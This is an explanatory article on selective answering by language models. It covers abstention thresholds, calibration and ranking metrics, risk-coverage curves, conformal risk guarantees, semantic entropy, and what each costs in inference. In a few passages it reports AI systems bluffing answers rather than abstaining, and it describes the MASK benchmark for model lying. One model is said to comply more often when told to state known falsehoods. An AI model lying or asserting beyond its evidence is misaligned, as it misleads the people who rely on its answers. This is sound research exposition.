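# The compute cost of honesty: how much inference reliable selective answering needs

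## What is selective answering, and what adds to its cost?

Selective answering means that an AI system answers only the questions it is likely to get right. For the rest, it can say that it does not know, ask the user a question, or pass the case to a stronger model or a person. Statisticians call this selective prediction. Researchers are interested in it for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models produce fluent false statements, or hallucinations, in the same tone as true ones.

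To answer selectively, a system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Some ways of getting that estimate take far more computation than the answer itself, which is why some people claim that honest models cost too much to run. Any test of that claim must use the computation needed for one ordinary answer as its baseline.

### The price of one answer

Suppose a user asks in what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. Software first splits the question into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so this question is about a dozen input tokens. The model then computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the answer is complete.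 The tokens it generates are the output tokens.

One complete run of this kind is called a sample. Because of the random choices, a second run can give a different answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's PhD dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong.

Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Users pay for the trace even if they see only a summary of it or nothing at all. OpenAI and Anthropic both bill it as output, and Google labels its output price "including thinking tokens".

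OpenAI charges separate rates for input tokens, cached input tokens (text its servers have recently processed) and output tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives a sample usage record for a small request with 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, 312 of them in the trace. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, the request would cost about 1.4 cents, nearly nine-tenths of it for the trace. A trace of 20,000 tokens would cost 80 cents. A Claude model may answer a simple factual question with no trace at all, in which case the same short exchange would cost about a sixth of a cent.

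So the price of one answer already varies several hundredfold, even without any attempt to make it reliable. It also depends on the model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40, and GPT-6.2 Sol at a quarter of those prices. Price is only a rough measure of compute because it includes the seller's margin, but buyers have to weigh price, rather than compute, against the damage from a wrong answer.

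### What a system can do instead of answering

- Abstention: the system gives no answer. "I don't know when the bridge opened."
- Clarification: the system asks for missing information first. "Which bridge do you mean?"
- Deferral: the system passes the question on. A small model on a phone sends it to a larger one in a data centre, or a library's chatbot hands it to a librarian.

Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a refusal to provide an answer, and considers it from the perspectives of the query, the model and human values. This definition therefore includes refusals of harmful requests, which have little to do with whether an answer would be right. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a language model as its grader, with instructions to count both "I am not sure" and replies that point out a problem in the question as abstentions.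 A reply that answers the question exactly as written, without enough caveats, does not count, but "Which bridge do you mean?" could well count. These differences in definition make abstention rates from different benchmarks hard to compare.

### Honesty, accuracy and deception

In the narrow sense that matters for selective answering, a system is honest if it does not assert more than its evidence supports. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it does not believe. Its term "negligent falsehood" is closer to the narrow sense, and refers to a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have understood this. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being right about when the bridge opened might answer "1932" without qualification. Although that year is correct, the model has claimed more than its evidence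 supports, and over many such questions most of its unqualified answers will be false.

Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they abstain and how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, so the older o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy. But o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. In terms of coverage (the share of questions answered) and risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), o4-mini had 99% coverage at 76% risk, and gpt-5-thinking-mini had 48% coverage at 54% risk. The second model is much more honest in the narrow sense, but it is still not reliable, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

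A model can also answer many questions correctly and bluff on the rest. In September, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy it had measured on its factual-recall test, 67.2%, but attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, tracks this habit with a hallucination rate, defined as wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not fully correct. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79%, while the three lowest hallucination rates belong to two versions of Google's large Gemini 4 and to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, which has a rate of 8%. OpenAI explains how a small model can do well here: one that can't process Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas one with some ability in the language has to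 estimate how reliable its answer would be. A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model is useful, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero.

Deliberate deception is a different problem. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from what the model believes, with the intent that someone accept it as true. To measure it, they first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about a fact, then ask about that fact several times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes. By this definition, a hallucination is not a lie, because the model does not contradict a belief. The test works only if researchers can identify a belief. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where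 researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. The narrow sense of honesty is easier to work with because it requires only the model's answers, some measure of their confidence, and a record of which ones were right.

The two failings can occur in the same model, and developers report them separately. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model complies more often than recent Claude models did when instructed to state something it knows is untrue, if it expects little harm. The assessment also reports that the model abstains less often than its predecessor on factual questions, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Selective answering is relevant only to the second finding, because a confidence estimate does not prevent a model from stating what it knows is untrue.

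### A score and a threshold

A selective system gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score is above a threshold, the system answers. Otherwise it abstains, asks or defers. Where to set the threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and any threshold works better when the score separates right answers from wrong ones more reliably.

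The simplest confidence score needs no extra inference. The model computes a probability for each token as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If the model writes "1932" as two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens, which here gives about 0.85. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that token probability is the only confidence signal built into how a model generates text. However, it measures how probable the wording is, which is not quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true.

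The other simple score is the confidence that the model states in words or figures, such as "I am 80% sure". A developer has to ask for it, which uses a few extra tokens. Ordinary users have only this stated confidence, or the hedging in a reply, to judge how sure the model is.

Studies disagree on which of the two is better. Among the earlier studies listed in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, another found token probability better for less common questions, and a third favored agreement among repeated samples over stated confidence. The paper itself found that which is better can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers. The comparison can also vary by language. On exam questions in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured an average calibration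 error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were about equal.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between each group's average confidence and its share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

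The other property is ranking, measured by the AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

A score can have either property without the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right.

| Score | On the five right answers | On the five wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
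|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |

Score A is badly calibrated, since answers with 90% confidence are always wrong. But it ranks the answers perfectly, so a threshold of 0.92 lets through all five right answers and no wrong ones. A designer who treated these scores as probabilities, and set the threshold at 0.80 to get answers with at least an 80% chance of being right, would let through all ten. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about the case of Score B, a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy. Such a score has no calibration error, but it does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so any threshold lets through all ten answers or none.

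Score A's fault can be repaired by relabelling the scale, but score B's cannot. With some questions whose answers are known, a designer can learn that 0.95 from score A means "right" and 0.90 means "wrong". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the same difference in four real models. Their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27. This fell to between 0.005 and 0.032 after a curve was fitted on a separate set of questions to map each stated level to the observed share of right answers. The AUROC of the stated confidence was only 0.53 to 0.60, not far above chance, and this kind of relabelling can't raise it because the answers stay in the same order. A calibrated score built on token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75.

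OpenAI argues that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy, which is plausible, and score B shows how little it can take. But a selective system also needs to rank its answers well, which requires information about each answer. Much of the computation in selective answering goes into obtaining that information.

### Where the costs arise

- Extra samples. Ten runs of the 1.4-cent request above cost about 14 cents. OpenAI charges for the tokens of every completion a developer requests.
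- Longer traces. At $40 per million output tokens, each additional thousand tokens of reasoning adds four cents.
- Verifier calls. A verifier is a second model or program that judges the answer. If it is a language model, it takes in the question and the answer as input and writes a verdict as output, possibly after a trace of its own. If it looks things up, OpenAI charges a cent per web search, plus the tokens of the text it retrieves.
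- Training. This is a one-off bill that the developer can spread over all later questions. Some training methods also cost a model part of its skill at solving problems, as Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found.
- Labelled data for setting the threshold. Somebody has to supply right answers to questions like the ones users will ask, and probably do so again when the model or the users change.
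- Delay. Several samples can run side by side, while a longer trace makes the user wait. Waiting has a market price: OpenAI's fastest service for GPT-6.2 Astra costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027, and requests that can wait up to eight hours cost 40% less than standard.
- The user's time. A clarifying question is cheap to generate, but the user has to read it, think and reply.
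- Expert time. Five minutes of a person paid $60 an hour cost $5, as much as some 350 of the 1.4-cent answers.
- The answer withheld. Some abstentions hold back an answer that would have been right, and the user then has to do without it or look elsewhere.

Abstaining early can also save compute, because the system doesn't have to generate a full solution. Yang and colleagues trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. In one mathematics setting, the decision and its rationale took about 151 tokens per question, and a model that states its decision first can stop even sooner. The saving disappears if the system generates the whole answer before withholding it.

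## What do risk-coverage curves show, and what can they guarantee?

The developer of a system with a confidence score must choose a threshold for answering. Raising the threshold withholds more wrong answers, but also more right ones. Researchers compare thresholds by plotting a risk-coverage curve, which shows the risk at each level of coverage.

### A curve from ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions. The developer marks each answer right or wrong and sorts them from most to least confident. Each row below gives the coverage and risk if the model answers only that question and the ones above it.

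| Confidence score | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 0.84 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.78 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.45 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Plotting the last two columns gives the curve. The wrong answer at 0.90 raises the risk from zero to 25%, and the next three right answers lower it to 14%, so a stricter threshold can increase the risk here. If the score ranked the answers perfectly, the three wrong ones would come last and the system could answer 70% of the questions without an error. An uninformative score would leave the risk around 30% at every coverage.

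*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines coverage and risk formally. Let g(x) be 1 if the system answers question x and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is E[g(X)], the expected share of questions the system answers. Risk is E[loss × g(X)] / E[g(X)], the average loss on the answered questions. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, risk is the probability that an answer is wrong.

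### Where to set the threshold

Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, found the best rule for machines that read printed characters. Poor printing made some characters ambiguous, and a machine could reject these instead of guessing. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection, and lowest for a correct reading. The best machine computes the expected loss of each possible decision, including rejection, and chooses the one with the smallest. Chow returned to the tradeoff between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper.

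For a system that answers questions, the rule reduces to one line. Say a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L), so that is the threshold. Applied to the ten answers above, and treating the scores as true probabilities, it gives:

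| L | Threshold | Answers given | Points | Points for answering all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| 20 | 0.952 | 2 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 7 − 60 = −53 |

At L = 1, abstaining gains nothing because the two withheld answers would have cancelled out. At L = 20, it avoids a large loss. By the same scoring, both OpenAI models compared earlier on SimpleQA would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, even at L = 1. At that penalty, o4-mini's 24% right and 75% wrong come to −51 points per hundred questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22% right and 26% wrong come to −4.

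A threshold of 0.75 sets the minimum score for giving an answer. Other answers score higher, so the expected risk is below 25%. The six answers given at L = 3 have an average score of 0.90, so their expected risk is about 10%.

Some errors can also be more serious than others. Chow noted that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which tested six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions, also assumes that wrongly supporting a claim is worse than wrongly refuting one. If wrongly supporting a claim loses 20 points and wrongly refuting one loses 3, a system needs 95% confidence to answer "supported" but only 75% to answer "refuted".

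Chow's rule has two practical weaknesses. First, it assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and reports better results on remote-sensing images with a separate threshold for each class. Second, the rule needs a value for L, which people often can't supply. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of putting a value on the mistakes and disengagements of a car's autopilot. The alternative is to set a maximum risk and find the highest coverage that stays within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares the two approaches and notes that there had been no general formal solution for the best strategy under a risk limit. Most of the guarantees below start from a risk limit.

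### One number for the whole curve

The most common single figure for comparing many methods is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for a finite set of answers, which is the average of the risks at each coverage. For the ten answers above, the AURC is the average of the last column, 0.153.

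AURC mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the ranking. On a large test, a model that gets 90% right but has a worthless confidence score has a risk of 10% at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.10. A model that gets only 60% right but ranks its answers perfectly has an AURC of 0.094. The two figures are almost the same, although the first model needs a better confidence score and the second needs better answers.

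Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found a worse problem. AURC can improve when both the answers and the ranking get worse. Ten answers from each of two invented systems are enough to show it:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7 | 6 |
| Places of the wrong answers, most confident first | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
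| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.170 |

System A has better accuracy and AUROC than system B, but a worse AURC because of its one very confident error. The most confident answer counts towards all ten of the averaged risks, and at 10% coverage it is the only answer included. With ten answers ranked by confidence, an error in first place adds 0.293 to the AURC, one in second place adds 0.193, and one in last place adds 0.010.

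AUGRC, in the last row, is the repair that Traub and colleagues propose. They divide the number of wrong answers given by the number of all questions, where ordinary risk divides it by the number of answered ones. They call the result generalized risk, and AUGRC is the area under its curve. It can be read as the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, averaged over the possible coverages. For a model with accuracy a:

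AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term is the amount an imperfect ranking adds, and the second is what remains when the ranking is perfect. AUGRC therefore still depends on both accuracy and ranking quality, but anyone who knows the accuracy can separate the two terms. For the ten answers in the first table, the first term is 0.050 and the second is 0.045.

The formula also lets us compare gains in AUROC with gains in accuracy, either of which extra computation might bring. For a model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, AUGRC is 0.098. Raising the AUROC to 0.85 lowers it to 0.077, and raising the accuracy to 75% lowers it to 0.078. For this model, ten more points of AUROC therefore reduce AUGRC about as much as five more points of accuracy.

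The choice of measure affects published rankings. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one case, a method with better accuracy and better confidence ranking still lost under AURC, largely because of a few confident errors among 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. Luo and colleagues, who train language models to reduce AURC, defend its heavy weight on confident answers because those answers remain as the threshold rises. That argument is fair for a system that will run at a strict threshold, but in a general comparison the weighting lets a few bad labels decide the result.

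### Lower risk at lower coverage

A system that answers fewer questions than another, with a lower error rate, may still be worse at choosing when to abstain. Suppose model X would get 90 of 100 questions right and abstains on half of them by tossing a coin. It gives 50 answers, of which about 5 are wrong, for a risk of 10% at 50% coverage. Model Y would get 80 right and withholds ten answers, all of them wrong. It gives 90 answers, of which 10 are wrong, for a risk of 11% at 90% coverage. X has the lower risk, but its abstentions do nothing to reduce it, while Y's cut its risk from 20% to 11%.

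To compare two systems fairly, we need their risk at the same coverage, or the answers they would have given to the questions they declined. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a risk of 54% at 48% coverage. If o4-mini had dropped answers at random to reach that coverage, its risk would have stayed at 76%. If it had ranked its answers perfectly, it would have kept all 24 right answers per hundred questions and 24 wrong ones, for a risk of 50%. So gpt-5-thinking-mini came close to the best that o4-mini could have done at that coverage. How much of this result comes from good ranking depends on the answers gpt-5-thinking-mini would have given to the other 52% of questions, which we can't determine from the published percentages.

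The same caution applies to Abdaljalil and colleagues' conclusion that knowing when to answer matters more than picking the best model. They found that accuracy differed only modestly between their six models, while abstention reduced risk substantially at moderate coverage. But any score that ranks answers better than chance reduces risk as coverage falls. The comparison also leaves out what users lose when a system withholds answers that a more accurate model could give.

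### From a curve to a guarantee

A risk-coverage curve describes a model's performance on questions that have already been graded, but a developer wants to know how it will perform on new ones. A threshold that looks safe on a sample may look that way partly by chance.

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the strongest possible guarantee, which is that the system makes no errors when it answers. Suppose a peach is ripe if it weighs more than some unknown whole number of grams, and the training data include an unripe peach of 140 g and a ripe one of 160 g. Every cutoff that fits the data classifies peaches up to 140 g as unripe and those of 160 g or more as ripe. The system can therefore classify these peaches with certainty, but has to abstain on those in between. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other error-free strategy has higher coverage. If the list of possible rules is finite, doubling the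 training data roughly halves the guaranteed upper limit on the abstention rate.

This guarantee requires the truth to follow one of the listed rules exactly, with no noise, which is unrealistic for questions put to a chatbot. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct a noise-free case, with infinitely many possible rules, in which any system that never errs must reject everything. Practical guarantees therefore allow a small risk, and also a small chance that the guarantee itself is wrong.

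The simplest guarantee needs only a calibration set, a collection of questions that resemble the ones users will ask and have known answers. The developer fixes the threshold in advance, runs the system, and checks the answers it gives. If the true risk were 1%, the chance that n answers were all correct would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. So 299 answers without an error show, with 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1%. With one error the developer needs 473 answers, and with two errors 628. Showing that the risk is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

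The 299 includes only questions the system answers, so a system with 50% coverage has to attempt about 600. That costs about $8 at the 1.4 cents per request used earlier, or $84 if each confidence estimate takes ten samples. If the answers can't be marked automatically, a person has to check each one, which costs about $1,500 at the $5 for five minutes assumed earlier, far more than the inference.

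The calculation fails if the developer tries many thresholds on the same questions and keeps the most flattering one. Geifman and El-Yaniv solve this with an algorithm that searches for the threshold and pays for the search:

1. Sort the labelled examples by confidence score and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the errors among the answers above it. From that count, compute an upper limit on the true risk, using the exact binomial formula behind the figures of 299 and 473.
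3. If the limit is below the target, try a more lenient threshold. If not, try a stricter one.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time.

Halving takes only about 15 steps for 25,000 examples. The algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the steps, so the guarantee holds for whichever threshold it ends on.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using about 25,000 images for calibration and as many for testing. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the classifier's five best guesses. With the risk limit set at 2% and guaranteed with 99.9% confidence, the ResNet-50 classifier answered 59% of the test images and got 1.9% of those wrong. Coverage rose to 88% with a 5% limit and fell to 38% with a 1% limit.

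They also compared two confidence scores. The first was the highest probability in the classifier's normal output, which needs no extra computation. The second came from repeating part of the computation many times with random units switched off and measuring how much the output varied. At 60% coverage on the harder ImageNet task, where only the top guess counts, risk was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two datasets of smaller images, the two scores performed almost identically. These were image classifiers from 2017, so the result is weak evidence about sampling from a language model, but it shows that a score that takes more computation doesn't necessarily rank predictions better.

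### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos and colleagues developed conformal risk control, which provides a different guarantee. It limits the expected loss, provided that the loss can only move in one direction as the threshold rises (Lin and Dong, 2026, *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*).

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled questions and wants at most 5% of all questions to get a wrong answer. The method picks the most lenient threshold at which (wrong answers + 1) / (99 + 1) is no more than 5%, so it allows at most four wrong answers. The added 1 counts the next user's question as an error. If that question comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to be any one of the hundred, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most 5%.

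The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too lenient. It also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, rather than of the questions answered. If the system answers 20 of 100 questions and 5 of those answers are wrong, the wrong answers are 5% of all questions but 25% of the answers it gives.

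The method doesn't apply directly to risk in the usual sense, because a stricter threshold can increase the share of answers that are wrong, even though it never increases the number of wrong answers. In the first table, risk rises from 14% to 25% as coverage falls from 70% to 40%.

Lin and Dong adapt the method to this case. Each accepted wrong answer adds to a running total and each accepted right answer subtracts from it, with weights that make the total zero when the risk is exactly at the limit. The total must fall slightly below zero at the chosen threshold and at every stricter candidate. With a limit of 15% and 100 accepted answers, their method allows 14 errors. The exact binomial formula at 95% confidence allows 8, and Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser formula, allows 2.

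The extra leniency raises coverage. Lin and Dong tested two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at a 15% risk limit. The system answered 46% of conversational questions from CoQA with an average risk of 14.3%, and 59% of medical exam questions from MedMCQA with an average risk of 13.8%. Coverage was 6 and 7 percentage points higher, respectively, than with Hoeffding's inequality, though the gain over the exact formula would probably be smaller. The tradeoff is that the guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that it holds as the calibration set becomes very large. Because the average risks were so close to the 15% limit, some individual calibrations probably exceeded it.

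### How many labelled questions, and how good?

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) test such guarantees in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They call their method conformal risk control, but it is closer to Geifman and El-Yaniv's, with the exact binomial formula and a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence. They use Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, all small models by current standards. Most of the tests use ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with a risk limit of 10%. In each of 500 trials, they split the questions randomly in half, calibrate on one half and test on the other.

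Even when the calibration and test questions were of the same kind, the risk on the test half exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice the promised 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sets, but a more likely cause is that they searched 100 thresholds without the correction that Geifman and El-Yaniv apply. The exact formula is valid at any sample size, so a small calibration set should reduce coverage rather than cause more failures. The test also exaggerates failures, because it measures risk on a few hundred answers and because a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more errors in the test half.

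They also measured how the number of labeled examples affects coverage. When they calibrated Llama afresh on ARC questions, 25 examples gave no coverage, because under the formula a 10% limit requires at least 29 answers without an error. Fifty examples gave 28% coverage, 100 gave 56%, 250 gave 68% and 500 gave 70%. Beyond the first few hundred examples, only better answers or a better score could have raised coverage much further.

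The labels must also have a lower error rate than the target. When the researchers flipped 10% of Qwen's calibration labels at random, coverage fell from 85% to under 9%, because correct answers labelled wrong used up the whole 10% error allowance. Such mistakes make a system too cautious, whereas a grader who accepts plausible wrong answers would hide real errors and make the threshold too lenient.

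### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that future questions come from the same source as the calibration set. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested a case where they don't, using a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions. When its own probabilities determined which questions it answered, it could answer only 48% of them at 80% accuracy. The researchers then trained a separate program, the calibrator, to predict the model's errors, and included in its training some unfamiliar questions from a different source than those in the test. This raised coverage to 56% at the same accuracy, but with no guarantee of a similar improvement on questions from other sources.

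Changing the instructions can make a calibrated threshold as unreliable as changing the questions can. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen with a standard prompt and then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the old threshold, the risk was 20%, twice the limit. Recalibration reduced it to 7%, but coverage dropped from 67% to 36%. A more formally worded prompt had almost no effect. Developers who change how much a model reasons should expect to recalibrate, and to pay for new labels if the old ones can't be reused.

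Guarantees can also fail when the kinds of questions stay the same but their proportions change. In another test, Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard ones to half. A single threshold broke the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each difficulty level, the figures were 0%, 0% and 11%.

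This is partly circular, because the researchers defined hard questions as those on which the model's own confidence was low. When they defined hard questions by another model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

### Who bears the remaining errors

An overall limit can also hide large differences between groups of people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied five image and text datasets and found that abstention raised average accuracy but could widen the gaps between groups, especially where a model relied on a misleading cue. For some groups, accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

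This happens when a model is confidently wrong about a group. Suppose it gets 40 of 100 cases from a small group right, but only 30 pass the threshold, 10 of them right and 20 wrong. Abstaining has lowered that group's accuracy from 40% to 33%, while accuracy for a larger group that the model handles well may have risen from 90% to 98%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric score distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. When they trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, abstaining improved every group's accuracy.

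Group-conditional methods try to enforce the limit in each group separately. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for each group, tighten all of them so that the limits hold simultaneously, and fall back on a broader group where a small one has too little data. Their groups are levels of question difficulty, so the results don't show what the method would do for groups of people. With no change in the mix of questions, they found:

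| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, group thresholds | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |

The two stronger models lost 22 to 37 points of coverage, more than they needed to lose to meet the overall limit. Their average risk fell to about 2%, when 10% was allowed. For Qwen, a single threshold set with half the permitted chance of failure reduced the share of trials over the limit to 5.4%, and the model still answered 83% of the questions. The group method is worth the lost coverage only if the limit has to hold in every group or the mix of questions is likely to change.

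Certifying groups separately also takes more labels. To certify five groups at 1% risk, with 95% confidence that all five certifications hold, a developer who splits the remaining 5% equally among the groups needs at least 459 error-free answers in each, or 2,295 in total. At $5 a check, the cost rises from about $1,500 to about $11,500.

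## How many samples does a reliable confidence estimate need?

Every guarantee in the previous section depends on a confidence score, and a score that ranks answers better allows more coverage at the same risk. A common way to improve the score is to run the model on the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Each run takes about as much compute as the original answer, so the total compute depends mostly on the number of runs.

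### Ten answers to one question

Suppose a model answers the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" ten times. Seven of the answers are 1932, two are 1923 and one is 1930.

Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer. In this example, that share is 0.7. Wang and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022 as a way to choose an answer by majority vote. Selective answering uses the share as the confidence score.

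A program can easily count agreement when the answers are numbers or letters. In free text, "1932" and "It opened in 1932" look like different answers to a program that compares strings. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, as *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes. Most later work builds on the version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*:

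1. Sample ten answers.
2. Take the answers one at a time. Ask a language model whether the new answer implies the first answer in an existing group, and whether that answer implies the new one. If both are true, add the new answer to the group. If it fits no group, start another.
3. Find each group's share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is a group's share.

Ten answers that fall into groups of seven, two and one have an entropy of 0.80. The entropy would be zero if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Farquhar and colleagues weight the groups by token probability in their main version, but they found that counting the answers in each group works about as well.

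Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. If the three minority answers had been three different years, self-consistency would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

The grouping can separate answers that agree. "19 March 1932" implies "1932", but not the other way round. If three of the seven answers gave the full date, a strict comparison would split the group and raise the entropy to 1.28, although all seven agree on the year. Farquhar and colleagues report an error of this kind on a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service.

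The evaluation covered 30 combinations of models and question sets, with open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over the exact wording. Both scores rely on repeated samples, so the difference comes from grouping answers by meaning.

### Counting the calls

Each comparison of two answers takes up to two calls, one for each direction. Ten answers require nine comparisons, or 18 calls, if they all agree, and 45 comparisons, or 90 calls, if they all differ. The ten answers about the bridge take about 22 calls, depending on their order. Farquhar and colleagues also generate the answer they assess in a separate run with little randomness, for a total of eleven runs of the main model.

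A comparison call is short, with perhaps 90 input tokens and a one-word reply. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, 22 of them cost about 2 cents, while ten samples cost 14 cents at 1.4 cents each. But if the model answers without a reasoning trace, ten samples cost only about 1.7 cents, and the comparisons double the total cost. A smaller model can make the comparisons more cheaply, and comparing multiple-choice answers doesn't require a model.

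Longer texts take many more calls. To check biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Each biography had about seven claims, so two questions per claim would require about 42 new answers, plus the calls to extract the claims, write the questions and compare the answers.

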